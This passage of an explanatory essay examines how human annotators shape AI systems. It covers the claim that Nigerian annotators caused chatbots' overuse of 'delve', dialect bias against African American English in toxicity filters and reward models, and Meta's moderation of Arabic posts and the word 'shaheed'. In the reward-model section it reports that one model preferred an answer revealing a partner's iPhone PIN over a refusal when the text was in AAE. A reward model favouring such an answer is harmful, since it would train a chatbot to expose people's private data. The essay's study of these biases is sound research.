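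Each word received a score based on how much more often Instruct used it, and a text's score was the sum of its words' scores. Llama Instruct then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward discarded versions that were too long or too short, or that contained *delve* or any of the other 20 notorious words. This left 8,710 versions. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of the same abstract and kept the 30 pairs that differed most. The two versions in each pair were almost equal in length.

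Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used. Ninety percent were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Nigeria was one of 17 African countries listed, but they do not report how many participants came from each country.

The researchers excluded 187 participants, or 47% of the total: 158 had failed attention checks, 18 had answered too quickly and 11 had completed too few items. The rest made 4,039 choices between two versions, and 52.4% of those choices were for the version rich in words that Llama Instruct favours.

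Juzek and Ward call this difference highly significant, but their main test treats the 4,039 choices as independent, when they came from about 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. Their regression, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, also gives an estimate of 52.4%, but the significance they report for it comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 55%. That range includes an even split, so the experiment makes a slight preference more likely but does not establish one.

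The exclusions may have hidden part of the effect. There was good reason to remove people who click at random, since random clicks pull the result towards 50%. But Juzek and Ward think rushed annotators may use certain words as a shortcut for judging quality, and excluding the fastest readers may have removed some who did this. Paid annotators on a deadline could have a stronger preference than the careful readers who remained.

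Readers chose the high-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it contained *nuanced*, one of the favoured words, and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. They may have recognised *nuanced*, too, as an AI word. Juzek and Ward noticed this difference only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

The experiment cannot explain *delve*, since none of its texts contained the word. It also cannot show that Africans have an unusual preference, because it had no comparison group from elsewhere. Americans might have chosen the same abstracts 52.4% of the time, or 55%. Juzek and Ward say that age, location, dialect and the nature of the task all remain possible explanations. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Juzek says that "causality is really hard to show".

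### How training could amplify a slight preference

A preference of 52.4% is too small for anyone to notice in conversation, and *delve* was impossible to miss. The mathematics of training offers a way to get from one to the other. As an illustration, take the 52.4% at face value and suppose that a reward model learns it exactly. Under the standard formula, the favoured text then scores higher than the other by

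ln(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096

Training pushes the assistant towards high-scoring texts, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from the model it started as. The strength of the penalty is a number called β. In the ideal case, where training finds the best possible balance between the two, each text's probability changes by a simple rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β), where r is the text's score

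With β = 0.1, the odds that the model writes the favoured text rather than the other rise by a factor of exp(0.096 / 0.1), or about 2.6. If the model was equally likely to write either text before training, it now writes the favoured one 72% of the time. The result depends heavily on β.

| β | Odds of the favoured text multiplied by | Its share, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52% |
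| 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the annotators' split. A weaker penalty exaggerates the split, because the model earns more reward by choosing the slightly better text nearly every time.

The calculation assumes that the two texts differ only in their favoured words, that all annotators share the average preference, and that a preference measured on scientific abstracts also applies to the ordinary answers annotators usually compare. Real reward models are noisy, and engineers generally stop training before it reaches the ideal balance. The calculation also amplifies the experiment's uncertainty. With β = 0.1, a true preference at the lower end of the 95% interval would make the favoured text slightly less common, while one at the upper end would multiply its odds by nine.

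Even a factor of 2.6 is much smaller than the changes in Llama. To make *firstly* 49 times as common in one round of training at β = 0.1, annotators would need to choose texts containing it about 60% of the time, other things being equal. In the experiment, the texts in each pair differed by several favoured words, yet participants chose the one with more of them only 52.4% of the time. Either real annotators had stronger preferences, or the penalty was weaker, or something else in post-training caused much of the increase.

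This general kind of amplification seems to happen. Juzek and Ward cite research in which small differences in annotators' preferences for formatting such as bold type and emoji led to large differences in what models produced.

### Demonstrations or comparisons?

Models learn from demonstrations before they learn from comparisons. Juzek and Ward set this earlier stage aside because they knew of no evidence that it causes models to overuse words. Two projects have since tested open models after each training stage, and both concluded that demonstrations play a large role.

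*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked versions of OLMo 3.1, an open model, to "Pick a word". The base model never picked *serendipity* in 199 answers, but after training on demonstrations, the model picked it 14% of the time. Preference training then cut this to 7%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. The demonstrations included a simulated random-word tool that returned *serendipity* more often than any other word, which may be where the model got it. Preference training therefore weakened a habit that demonstrations had started, though picking one word is very different from writing an abstract.

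*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) examines whole texts. The researchers removed a model's AI-sounding style and measured how much this lowered the share of its texts that a detector flagged. The effect was usually largest right after training on demonstrations. For OLMo's scientific abstracts, however, the share fell by 9 points after training on demonstrations and by 22 after preference training. Juzek and Ward also used scientific abstracts, so their explanation may hold better for abstracts than for chatbot prose in general.

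This evidence doesn't rule out that annotators influenced how chatbots write. A Nigerian contractor who used *delve* in a demonstration would have taught the model the word directly, even if no one preferred it. In that case, a preference of 52.4% between two abstracts would be evidence about a different stage of training.

Some papers cite Juzek and Ward as if they had settled the question. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that they found preference training to be the most likely origin of words such as *delve*. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) says, more accurately, that their first study is consistent with a role for human feedback but does not identify it as the source.

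The words ChatGPT overuses also changed faster than a dialect does. Given the same summaries, the later model GPT-4o-mini used *delves* 23 times per million words, down from 183, while *underscores* rose from 60 to 1,049. OpenAI may have corrected one word and missed the other, or its annotators may have grown tired of *delve*. The shift does not refute Hern, since a company can change its annotators between models, but a fixed Nigerian preference cannot explain the whole list.

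### Llama with and without Nigerian annotators

Chooi looked for a natural experiment. In March 2024, as Jon Gold reported, Remotasks cut off its workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. Meta released Llama 2 eight months before the cutoff and Llama 3.1 four months after it. If Nigerians helped train the first model and not the second, post-training should have moved only Llama 2 towards Nigerian English.

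To test this, Chooi gave the base and post-trained versions of both models the same prompts and counted pairs of neighbouring words in their answers. The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how much two sets of counts differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. For each model, Chooi took the distance to US English and subtracted the distance to Nigerian English, so a larger result means the model is relatively closer to Nigerian English.

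| Model | Distance from US English | Distance from Nigerian English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 post-trained | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 post-trained | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

Post-training raised the difference by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1. Subtracting the second change from the first gives a "difference-in-difference" of 0.0049. The subtraction is meant to cancel out anything that affected both models equally, such as a general tendency of post-training to make prose more formal.

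The shifts are tiny, and Chooi gives no margins of error, so they might not appear with a different set of prompts. Post-training also moved Llama 2 further from both varieties of English, though slightly less so from the Nigerian one.

Chooi then searched for the word pairs behind the result. Pairs more typical of both the Nigerian texts and the post-trained Llama 2 included "it is" and "is not". Those more typical of the American texts and the post-trained Llama 3.1 included "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi connects this difference with the prestige of formal English in Nigeria, where most people learn the language at school and some call bad English "colloquial". But in a survey that Chooi cites, 87% of students at one Nigerian college used contractions in their writing.

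Genre could also explain the same lists. The pairs on the Nigerian side also include "such as", "can be" and "by the", which suit explanatory prose from any country. The American side has "i was", "and then" and "trying to", which are common in stories and blogs. Both base models were also closer to the Nigerian texts, even though, as Chooi notes, they had trained mainly on American web pages and annotators had not yet worked on them. This suggests that the two collections differ in more than nationality. Chooi acknowledges the problem but could not find two collections with matching genres.

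The comparison also depends on a guess about who trained the models. Chooi thinks it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, partly because Meta later bought 49% of the company. But Meta would not tell Dzieza where its annotators were, and it was also a customer of Surge AI. Even if Nigerians did help train Llama 2, Meta could have kept using their labels for Llama 3.1 after they lost access to the platform. Meta could also have changed its guidelines or demonstrations between the two models. If it had decided to make Llama sound friendlier, the model would have used more contractions regardless of who labelled the data.

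The word *delve* itself provides little evidence for the conjecture. Post-training raised the number of word pairs containing it from 1 to 7 in Llama 2 and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1. The proportional rise is slightly larger for Llama 2, but Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian annotators, ended up using the word more. Chooi rightly draws no conclusion from such small numbers.

### What would settle it

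The conjecture is right that African annotators compared chatbot answers and that training can enlarge a small preference. But it is uncertain whether Nigerian English favours *delve*, and no experiment has shown that Nigerians prefer texts containing it or like such words more than other people do. Hern's explanation is possible, but hurried annotators of any nationality would explain the evidence about equally well.

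In a direct test, researchers would recruit annotators of similar age and education in Nigeria, Kenya, the Philippines and the United States, and give them all the same guideline and the same answers to compare. Some pairs would differ only in one phrase, such as *delves into* or *looks at*. Half the annotators in each country would work under a tight time limit. If dialect matters, Nigerians should favour *delve* more than the others even with plenty of time. The time limit should have a similar effect in every country if haste matters.

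The experiment would need to be large. Researchers would need about 6,800 independent choices from each country to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 52.4% preference in one from an even split in the other, and more if the same people and pairs recur. They would then train copies of one base model on each group's choices, with identical demonstrations and several runs per group, and count the words each copy used. Chooi proposes a similar experiment with identical models and annotators from different English-speaking populations.

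The main obstacle to testing this is that *delve* has become notorious, so annotators recruited now may avoid it whatever their dialect. Studying them would also reveal little about who trains current models, because many Nigerians can no longer get this work. In 2026 Techsoma described DataAnnotation.tech as inaccessible to most Nigerian applicants and reported a black market in accounts registered abroad.

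OpenAI may already have better evidence in its records from 2022, which predate the jokes about the word. For every comparison in which only one answer contained *delve*, it could check which answer the annotator chose and which country the annotator was in. Some of the recorded locations would be false, but a strong national preference should still show up.

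## African American English labelled as offensive

Annotators often judge texts in a dialect they do not speak. In the United States, researchers have studied this problem for African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. Many Black Americans speak it, though some never do and many use it only in some situations. If annotators mistake ordinary AAE for abuse, a filter trained on their labels will remove harmless posts, disproportionately ones by Black writers.

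### Three phrases an outsider can misread

In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean exactly the same as "I saw him yesterday." *His ass* works like a pronoun and refers to the whole person, so a speaker can also say "call his ass" or "miss his ass." A phrase like "fight his ass" is hostile because of the verb. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company Alphabet, gave the sentence with *him* a toxicity score of 6% and the one with *his ass* a score of 95%.

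Irwin (2015), in *Expressive meaning in an AAE attributive construction*, discusses a related use in "get all that ugly-ass junk out of here". Here *-ass* attaches to an adjective and expresses the speaker's annoyance about the junk without insulting anyone.

A friendly greeting in AAE may include the n-word in its form ending in *-a*. Many Black speakers have reclaimed the word, once aimed at them as a slur, and use this form to express friendship or belonging. Perspective gave one such greeting a toxicity score of 90%, compared with 7% for "What's up, bro!"

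A guideline can explain *his ass* and *ugly-ass* in a couple of lines. The greeting is harder to explain because the same words from a white stranger may well be an insult. To label it correctly, an annotator needs to know who is speaking to whom, but usually sees only the text.

### Dialect and labels in two collections of tweets

Sap and colleagues examined two datasets often used to train filters. Crowdworkers had sorted about 25,000 tweets in one dataset into hate speech, offensive and neither, and 100,000 in the other into hateful, abusive, spam and none of these. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census data on race. The program gives the probability that a tweet is in AAE, based on its words.

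The higher that probability, the more often annotators had labelled the tweet offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35). No single word accounted for these correlations, but the correlation between AAE and the "hateful" label in the larger dataset fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when the researchers left out tweets with the reclaimed n-word.

They then trained a classifier on each dataset. The table shows how often each classifier gave a label to tweets that annotators had not given that label.

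| Training data | Wrong label | Tweets in AAE | Tweets in white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These errors add to any bias in the labels, since the classifiers flagged AAE tweets that the annotators had not flagged. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that a model might exaggerate a link between dialect and abuse even if every label were correct.

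Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset correctly labelled 94% of AAE tweets and only 88% of white-aligned ones. The dataset's creators had searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, and annotators labelled more than three quarters of the tweets "offensive". A classifier that tends to assign that label will usually match the annotators, and it mislabels too few harmless tweets to lower its accuracy much.

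The dialect program identifies AAE by vocabulary, so it may mistake swearing or youth slang for AAE. If it does, the correlations partly show that annotators dislike swearing. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran their classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their own race. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset rated 20.0% of African American authors' tweets as offensive and 13.5% of white authors' tweets. Grouping tweets by the program's guess at their dialect had given figures of 38.7% and 18.5%. The gap still appears without the program, though it is smaller, as expected given that many African Americans tweet in mainstream English.

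Tweets in one dialect may also really contain more abuse. Sap and colleagues assume that they do not, but concede that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, partly addressed this by comparing tweets that shared a particular keyword. Classifiers trained on five datasets, one of which Davidson had helped create, still flagged AAE more often, though the gap was usually smaller. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, controlled for grammar and meaning and added transcripts of spoken interviews. Most of the six tools tested still showed a bias against AAE. Differences in what people say therefore probably explain only some of the gap.

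### Telling annotators about the writer

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would choose different labels if they knew more about the writer. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and collected five new answers to each tweet under three conditions, using different crowdworkers for each condition. About three quarters of the workers were white.

In the control condition, workers saw only the tweet. In the dialect condition, they also saw a note that an AI system predicted the tweet was in African American English (AAE). In the race condition, they saw the tweet with a note that its author was likely to be Black. Workers could tick a box if the guess seemed wrong. They all answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table shows their answers for AAE tweets.

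| Condition | Could offend anyone: yes | Maybe | No | Offends me: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 23.2% |
| Race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Both notes significantly reduced the number of tweets that workers thought could offend someone. Only the note about race significantly changed what workers themselves found offensive.

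The researchers also changed the guideline, although people often cite this result as evidence that annotators are biased until someone reminds them of race. In both conditions with notes, the researchers told annotators that certain words are "usually less toxic when used by a minority", and listed the reclaimed n-word and the suffix *-ass* as harmless in AAE. In the race condition, a table of examples gave the author's race next to the right answer. One example, by a Black author, was "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game", with the answer "not toxic".

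The workers received a guess about the writer, a rule about particular words and, in one condition, worked examples of the rule. A worker who had never seen this use of *-ass* could have changed their answer because of the rule alone. Separating the effects of the rule and the guess would take a fourth group that saw only the rule and a fifth that saw only the guess. If the rule caused most of the change, a project could correct many labels by adding two lines to its guideline, without guessing anyone's race.

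Fewer "yes" answers also do not necessarily mean better labels. Sap and colleagues had no labels from AAE speakers for comparison, so they could not tell whether workers had stopped flagging harmless tweets or had become more lenient towards everything in AAE, including real insults. They mention that people who do not want to seem prejudiced may answer differently. Such leniency would hurt the targets of insults in AAE, who may well be Black themselves. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, adds that telling annotators about race can strengthen their biases rather than reduce them.

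In the race condition, 30% of the answers were still "yes", and some of those were probably right, since the experiment deliberately included tweets from every category of abuse. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, a later paper, is less careful and treats the original labels as wrong because annotators who know the dialect and race do not choose them.

### Annotators' beliefs

If some annotators object to AAE more than others, a project could choose its annotators differently. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) looked for traits that predict these objections. In one study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts: five in AAE, five with swearwords and five with anti-Black content. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post received two ratings from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black participants. Participants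 in both studies also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs.

Racist beliefs predicted who overlooked racism much better than they predicted who objected to AAE. In the study with 15 posts, these beliefs had a correlation of −0.57 with rating the anti-Black posts as racist, but only 0.09 with rating the AAE posts as racist, which is less than 1% of the variation in the AAE ratings. No trait significantly predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts. However, the researchers had excluded AAE posts with vulgar words, including phrases like *his ass*.

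In the larger set of posts, which did include such words, conservatives rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The difference in racism ratings was largest for posts with the reclaimed n-word.

To the researchers' surprise, Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts. But only about 83 of the 641 participants were Black, so the measured difference of 0.14 standard deviations has a margin of error of roughly 0.23. The true difference could be as large as the 0.30 they found for anti-Black posts. The researchers also note that Black people differ in how they regard AAE, and that many non-Black people now use it online. Being Black is therefore an imperfect guide to whether an annotator knows the dialect or approves of a particular phrase.

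### Rater pools from the groups under discussion

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Google recruited annotators by identity. A vendor assembled three groups of American raters: African American, LGBTQ, and a control group who were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments came from a sample that mentioned African Americans and another third from one that mentioned LGBTQ people. The researchers did not select comments for dialect, so the study cannot show whether African American raters would label AAE more accurately.

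The African American and control groups did not differ significantly in how toxic they found the comments overall. The control group had 29% lower odds of seeing a threat in a comment. It was also slightly less likely to see attacks on someone's identity, but slightly more likely to see insults.

The two groups of raters disagreed in both directions, so averages hide much of the disagreement. All five control raters found a sarcastic remark that a man was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist" toxic. None of the African American raters did, apparently because they read it as a complaint about racism. Another commenter remarked, with a "Jus' sayin'", that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims were white. All five African American raters found this toxic, and no control rater did.

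On about 12% of comments, the two groups' average toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since two groups of five people from the same population would also disagree on some comments. A second control group would have shown how many, but the researchers did not recruit one. They found that 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those on which the averages matched exactly.

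The vendor's screening may also have made the groups more alike. The vendor tested candidates on 50 questions, required at least 75% correct and picked the highest scorers, much as OpenAI had screened for agreement with its researchers. To limit this effect, Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous examples about the two identities out of the test.

Filters trained on each group's labels gave mixed results. On one test of hate speech, the chance that the filter ranked a hateful text above a harmless one was 75% with the control group's labels, 71% with the African American group's and 79% with the LGBTQ group's. On ordinary news comments, the African American group's labels did best and the LGBTQ group's worst. But ordinary crowdworkers had supplied the gold labels for the news comments, so a filter that reflected a minority's view would lose points wherever that view differed from theirs. (Whether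 ratings differ between demographic groups on chatbot conversations is a question for the DICES and PRISM datasets.)

### Reward models

A chatbot could acquire a similar bias through its reward model, which scores answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A program then rewrote the prompts and answers in AAE using rules of grammar and pronunciation. "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", because AAE speakers can leave out *is* and the possessive *-s*. One reward model gave the higher score to a refusal in mainstream English, but to an answer that supplied a PIN in AAE.

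All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often when the texts were rewritten in AAE. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. The rewriting itself may have caused part of the drop. AAE speakers had judged that the rewriting rules preserve meaning, but rated the resulting texts only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. One rewritten answer contains "uploat" instead of "upload", and a reward model might give odd spelling a lower score in any dialect.

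Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of matching texts in the two dialects. With the program's versions, every model scored mainstream English higher. With 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAE significantly higher and two showed no significant difference. These pairs are more natural, but they came mainly from Twitter and had no prompt, whereas reward models are designed to score responses to prompts. Neither test alone can establish that the models generally score AAE lower.

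When a question was in AAE, all 17 models scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in AAE. Training with such scores would push a chatbot towards mainstream English, whichever variety the user speaks. This is not clearly a fault, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A user may want a chatbot to understand AAE but not to reply in it.

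*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. Eight of ten reward models scored the two versions significantly differently, but the direction varied by task. Questions about algorithms scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning questions scored higher in AAE. The effects were all small, and by themselves they should hardly affect a chatbot, because training compares answers to the same question. If an AAE question lowers both answers' scores by 0.4, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the predicted preference. The errors in *Rejected Dialects* matter more because the dialect changed which answer scored higher.

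Neither project traced the bias back to annotators. Reward models usually start as language models already trained on web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Caricatures* that AAE was scarce in all 12 collections of training text they examined, making up as little as 0.007% of documents. Most of the filters that developers use to remove toxic or low-quality pages were also more likely to keep mainstream English than AAE. If such a filter learned from labels like those on the tweets, annotators who misread AAE may have reduced the amount of it in later models' training data.

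### Newer models

Dialect still causes problems for newer language models. Yang found that every family of models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoned less accurately when a problem was written in AAE. In a set of smaller open models, AAE reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while typing errors and translation into other languages reduced it by at most 1.2 points. Unusual spelling therefore probably doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy with AAE.

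*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) is the closest recent test of offensiveness. It examined eight systems that platforms could use to replace Perspective, which is being retired. Most of the systems are from GPT-4o's generation, so newer ones may do better. They were tested on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or hostile.

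The systems rarely agreed with the majority of these annotators beyond what chance would produce, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system did worse than chance. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, although its makers designed it to check requests to chatbots rather than posts.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which largely settled who was speaking, and several of the systems can only classify a text as harmful or not, without identifying whether a slur is reclaimed. The majority vote also makes the community look more united than it was. Members of the same community often disagreed, so the dataset includes every annotator's answer instead of a single gold label.

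Chance and Chang also adapted the 2019 experiment, using a model instead of crowdworkers and checking its judgments against community labels. They added a line to the policy of Google's ShieldGemma saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's average estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for hostile ones. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute the improvement to the model, which had been flagging too much, becoming more lenient overall. They warn that it would now miss more real abuse.

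## Arabic posts on Facebook: moderation without the right dialect

When a Facebook moderator decides that a post breaks the rules, Facebook removes the post and the decision becomes a label. Meta, Facebook's owner, uses these labels to train the classifiers that find and remove other posts. Moderators are therefore also annotators, and their mistakes can affect many posts they never read.

The risk is high in Arabic, which more than 400 million people speak in many dialects. Elswah (2024) notes in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* that *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Insults vary between countries too, and Meta keeps a list of slurs for each country. But moderators told Elswah that they had to judge posts from anywhere in the Arab world, whatever their own dialect.

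### The review of May 2021

In May 2021 a dispute over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to protests and then to fighting between Israel and Hamas. Civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, called for an independent investigation. Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022.

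BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, examined individual cases and analysed internal data. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of speakers in Israel and Palestine. Meta's systems also flagged possible violations before any user had reported them at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew.

BSR attributed the higher rate of flagging largely to two causes. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations draws on US terrorism lists, which focus disproportionately on Muslim groups and include Hamas, a governing power in Gaza. Meta also had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, so it missed more violations in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. Meta wrongly removed some posts and wrongly left others up in both languages. For example, it removed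 harmless posts by Israelis and left up some posts that praised Hamas or incited violence against Israelis.

The review contains no error rates because BSR thought the data too weak to publish in detail. Nobody had a reliable estimate of how many posts in each language broke the rules, so some of the gap in flagging may reflect a real difference in violations.

BSR named two possible causes of wrongful removals for Meta to investigate. Posts may have gone to reviewers who did not know the dialect, and Arabic classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic. BSR considered the second likely because the dialect is less common and the reviewers who labeled the training data probably made errors themselves. Haste must also have played a part, because on peak days the number of cases rose to as much as ten times the usual level and Meta had too few reviewers in either language.

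In the best-documented mistake, a worker at one of Meta's vendors put #AlAqsa on a list of blocked hashtags while adding terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. People were using the hashtag to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered a few days earlier. The mistake had nothing to do with dialect, and almost any Arabic speaker could have spotted it, but the vendor's staff could add terms without Meta's approval.

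BSR found no evidence that Meta intended to treat Palestinians worse, but concluded that the company's policies and practices had that effect. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the review but accused Meta of "constant and deliberate actions" to censor Palestinians.

### From a misread post to an automatic removal

*PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed”* (2024), Meta's response to a later Oversight Board opinion, describes how the company uses reviewers' labels. Together with BSR's findings, it shows how a dialect error could spread. For example, a Moroccan might hear a threat in a Palestinian idiom that means only that the speaker is fed up.

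1. A classifier flags a post containing the idiom. Meta places it in the queue for review according to how severe the possible violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.
2. A Moroccan reviewer removes the post and marks the policy on violence as the reason.
3. The author receives a strike, which can make their other posts harder to find. The strike stays unless they appeal and win.
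4. The reviewer's decision becomes a training label, and the classifier learns to associate the idiom with violence.
5. The next post with the idiom gets a higher score. If the score is high enough, the system removes the post before any person has read it.

The mistake does more harm when reviewers make it consistently. Suppose 100 harmless posts contain the idiom, and the system automatically removes any post with an estimated 90% or higher chance of breaking a rule. If reviewers wrongly remove 60 of the posts, a well-calibrated classifier will put the chance at about 60%, and the system will keep sending such posts to people. If reviewers wrongly remove 95, the estimate will rise to about 95%, and the system will remove such posts automatically. High agreement among reviewers also hides the mistake, because a test against their labels would count 95% of the removals as correct when all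 of them were wrong.

Meta has auditors check reviewers' decisions, but an auditor will catch this error only if they know the idiom. The company also deliberately sends reviewers the kinds of post that its classifiers handle badly. This is a good way to improve a classifier when the reviewers know the dialect, but otherwise Meta collects more wrong labels for the posts where it most needs accurate ones.

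BSR did not report tracing individual labels into the classifiers, so how often any of this happens is unknown. But Meta has acted on the suspected cause. It launched a system in November 2024 that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritises it for the moderators most likely to understand it, according to its final update on the review (Meta, 2025). Meta expects fewer errors but gives no figures from before and after the launch. Better routing should also improve new training labels, though it does not correct the old ones.

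### The rule on "shaheed"

English speakers usually translate *shaheed* as "martyr", which covers only part of its meaning. The word can also refer to bearing witness, as the Oversight Board explains in *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024). People use it for those who die in war, in natural disasters, from violence or while performing a religious duty. New Zealand's government has used the plural, *shuhada*, for the victims of the Christchurch shooting. *Shaheed* is also a first name and a surname, and many other languages have borrowed it.

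Meta keeps an unpublished list of dangerous organisations and people, including terrorists, hate groups and criminals. For years, it told reviewers that calling anyone on the list *shaheed* always counted as praise, which the rules prohibited. Users could apply the word to anyone else. When it asked the Board for advice, Meta (2023) said it believed that *shaheed* led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. That estimate came from the impressions of its experts and reviewers, but an analysis of two months of decisions found that the word accounted for the largest category of removals under the policy.

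Meta normally lets users report on, condemn or neutrally discuss people on the list, but it made no such exceptions for *shaheed*. A news outlet could quote someone who used the word but could not use it itself. The Board gives the example of a resident's complaint about the state of a local road, which Meta would remove if the road's name included *shaheed* and the name of someone on the list. Meta would also remove a post by a human rights defender who called a listed person *shaheed* while condemning their execution without trial. Each removal brought a severe strike, which could make the user lose their account sooner.

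The rule caused these removals. Even a reviewer who understood every word of the complaint about the road, and drove on that road every day, would have had to remove it. Palestinian and Moroccan reviewers would therefore have given it the same label. The misread idiom was a reviewer's error, and rewriting the rule on *shaheed* would not prevent it.

The Board argued that the blanket ban also discouraged reviewers from considering context, which led them to remove posts about people who were not on the list. For example, someone might call a relative *shaheed* after a terrorist attack and condemn the attackers by name. The rule allowed this post, but a hurried reviewer might see the word next to a terrorist's name and remove the post.

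Meta had much of the cultural knowledge it needed about four years before it changed the rule. In 2020 it consulted 44 outside people and organisations, including linguists and scholars of Islam, and learned that the word's meaning depends on context and that some uses express no praise. It developed two alternatives to the rule but adopted neither. The company worried that reviewers could not reliably judge users' intent across so many posts, and that allowing the word might help some people glorify terrorists.

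### After the Board's opinion

In March 2024 the Board recommended ending the blanket ban. It said Meta should remove a post that calls a listed person *shaheed* only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to use or carry one, or a reference to an event that Meta has designated, such as a terrorist attack. Even then, Meta should allow news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta had proposed six signals, including military language, which the Board thought too broad.

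The Board had also commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word after the Hamas-led attacks of October 7, 2023. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the rest described Palestinian casualties. This is good evidence that the word has many ordinary uses, but weaker evidence about how often people use it to praise terrorists, because the researchers could not see posts that Meta had already removed.

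Some Board members disagreed with the recommendation. Terrorist organisations use *shaheed* to honour people who commit violence, and these members feared that this helps with recruitment. Others thought there was too little data on harm or wrongful removals to justify a looser rule. CyberWell's *Shaheed* also criticises the Board for loosening the rules on glorifying violence. Neither Meta nor the Board found research showing that using the word increases violence, though both knew of individual terrorism cases in which it had appeared.

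Before it decided, Meta had its policy and enforcement teams use draft guidance to label real posts from several important markets, much as linguists test a guideline with a pilot. In July 2024 the company accepted the new rule in full, saying that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content. It did not publish the labels or the number of posts.

Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports that the Board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts that contained *shaheed* and had over 50,000 views after the change. The increase is consistent with fewer wrongful removals. But it includes every use of the word, so it cannot show how many of the extra posts praised terrorists. The war in Gaza could also have changed how often people wrote the word or how many others read it.

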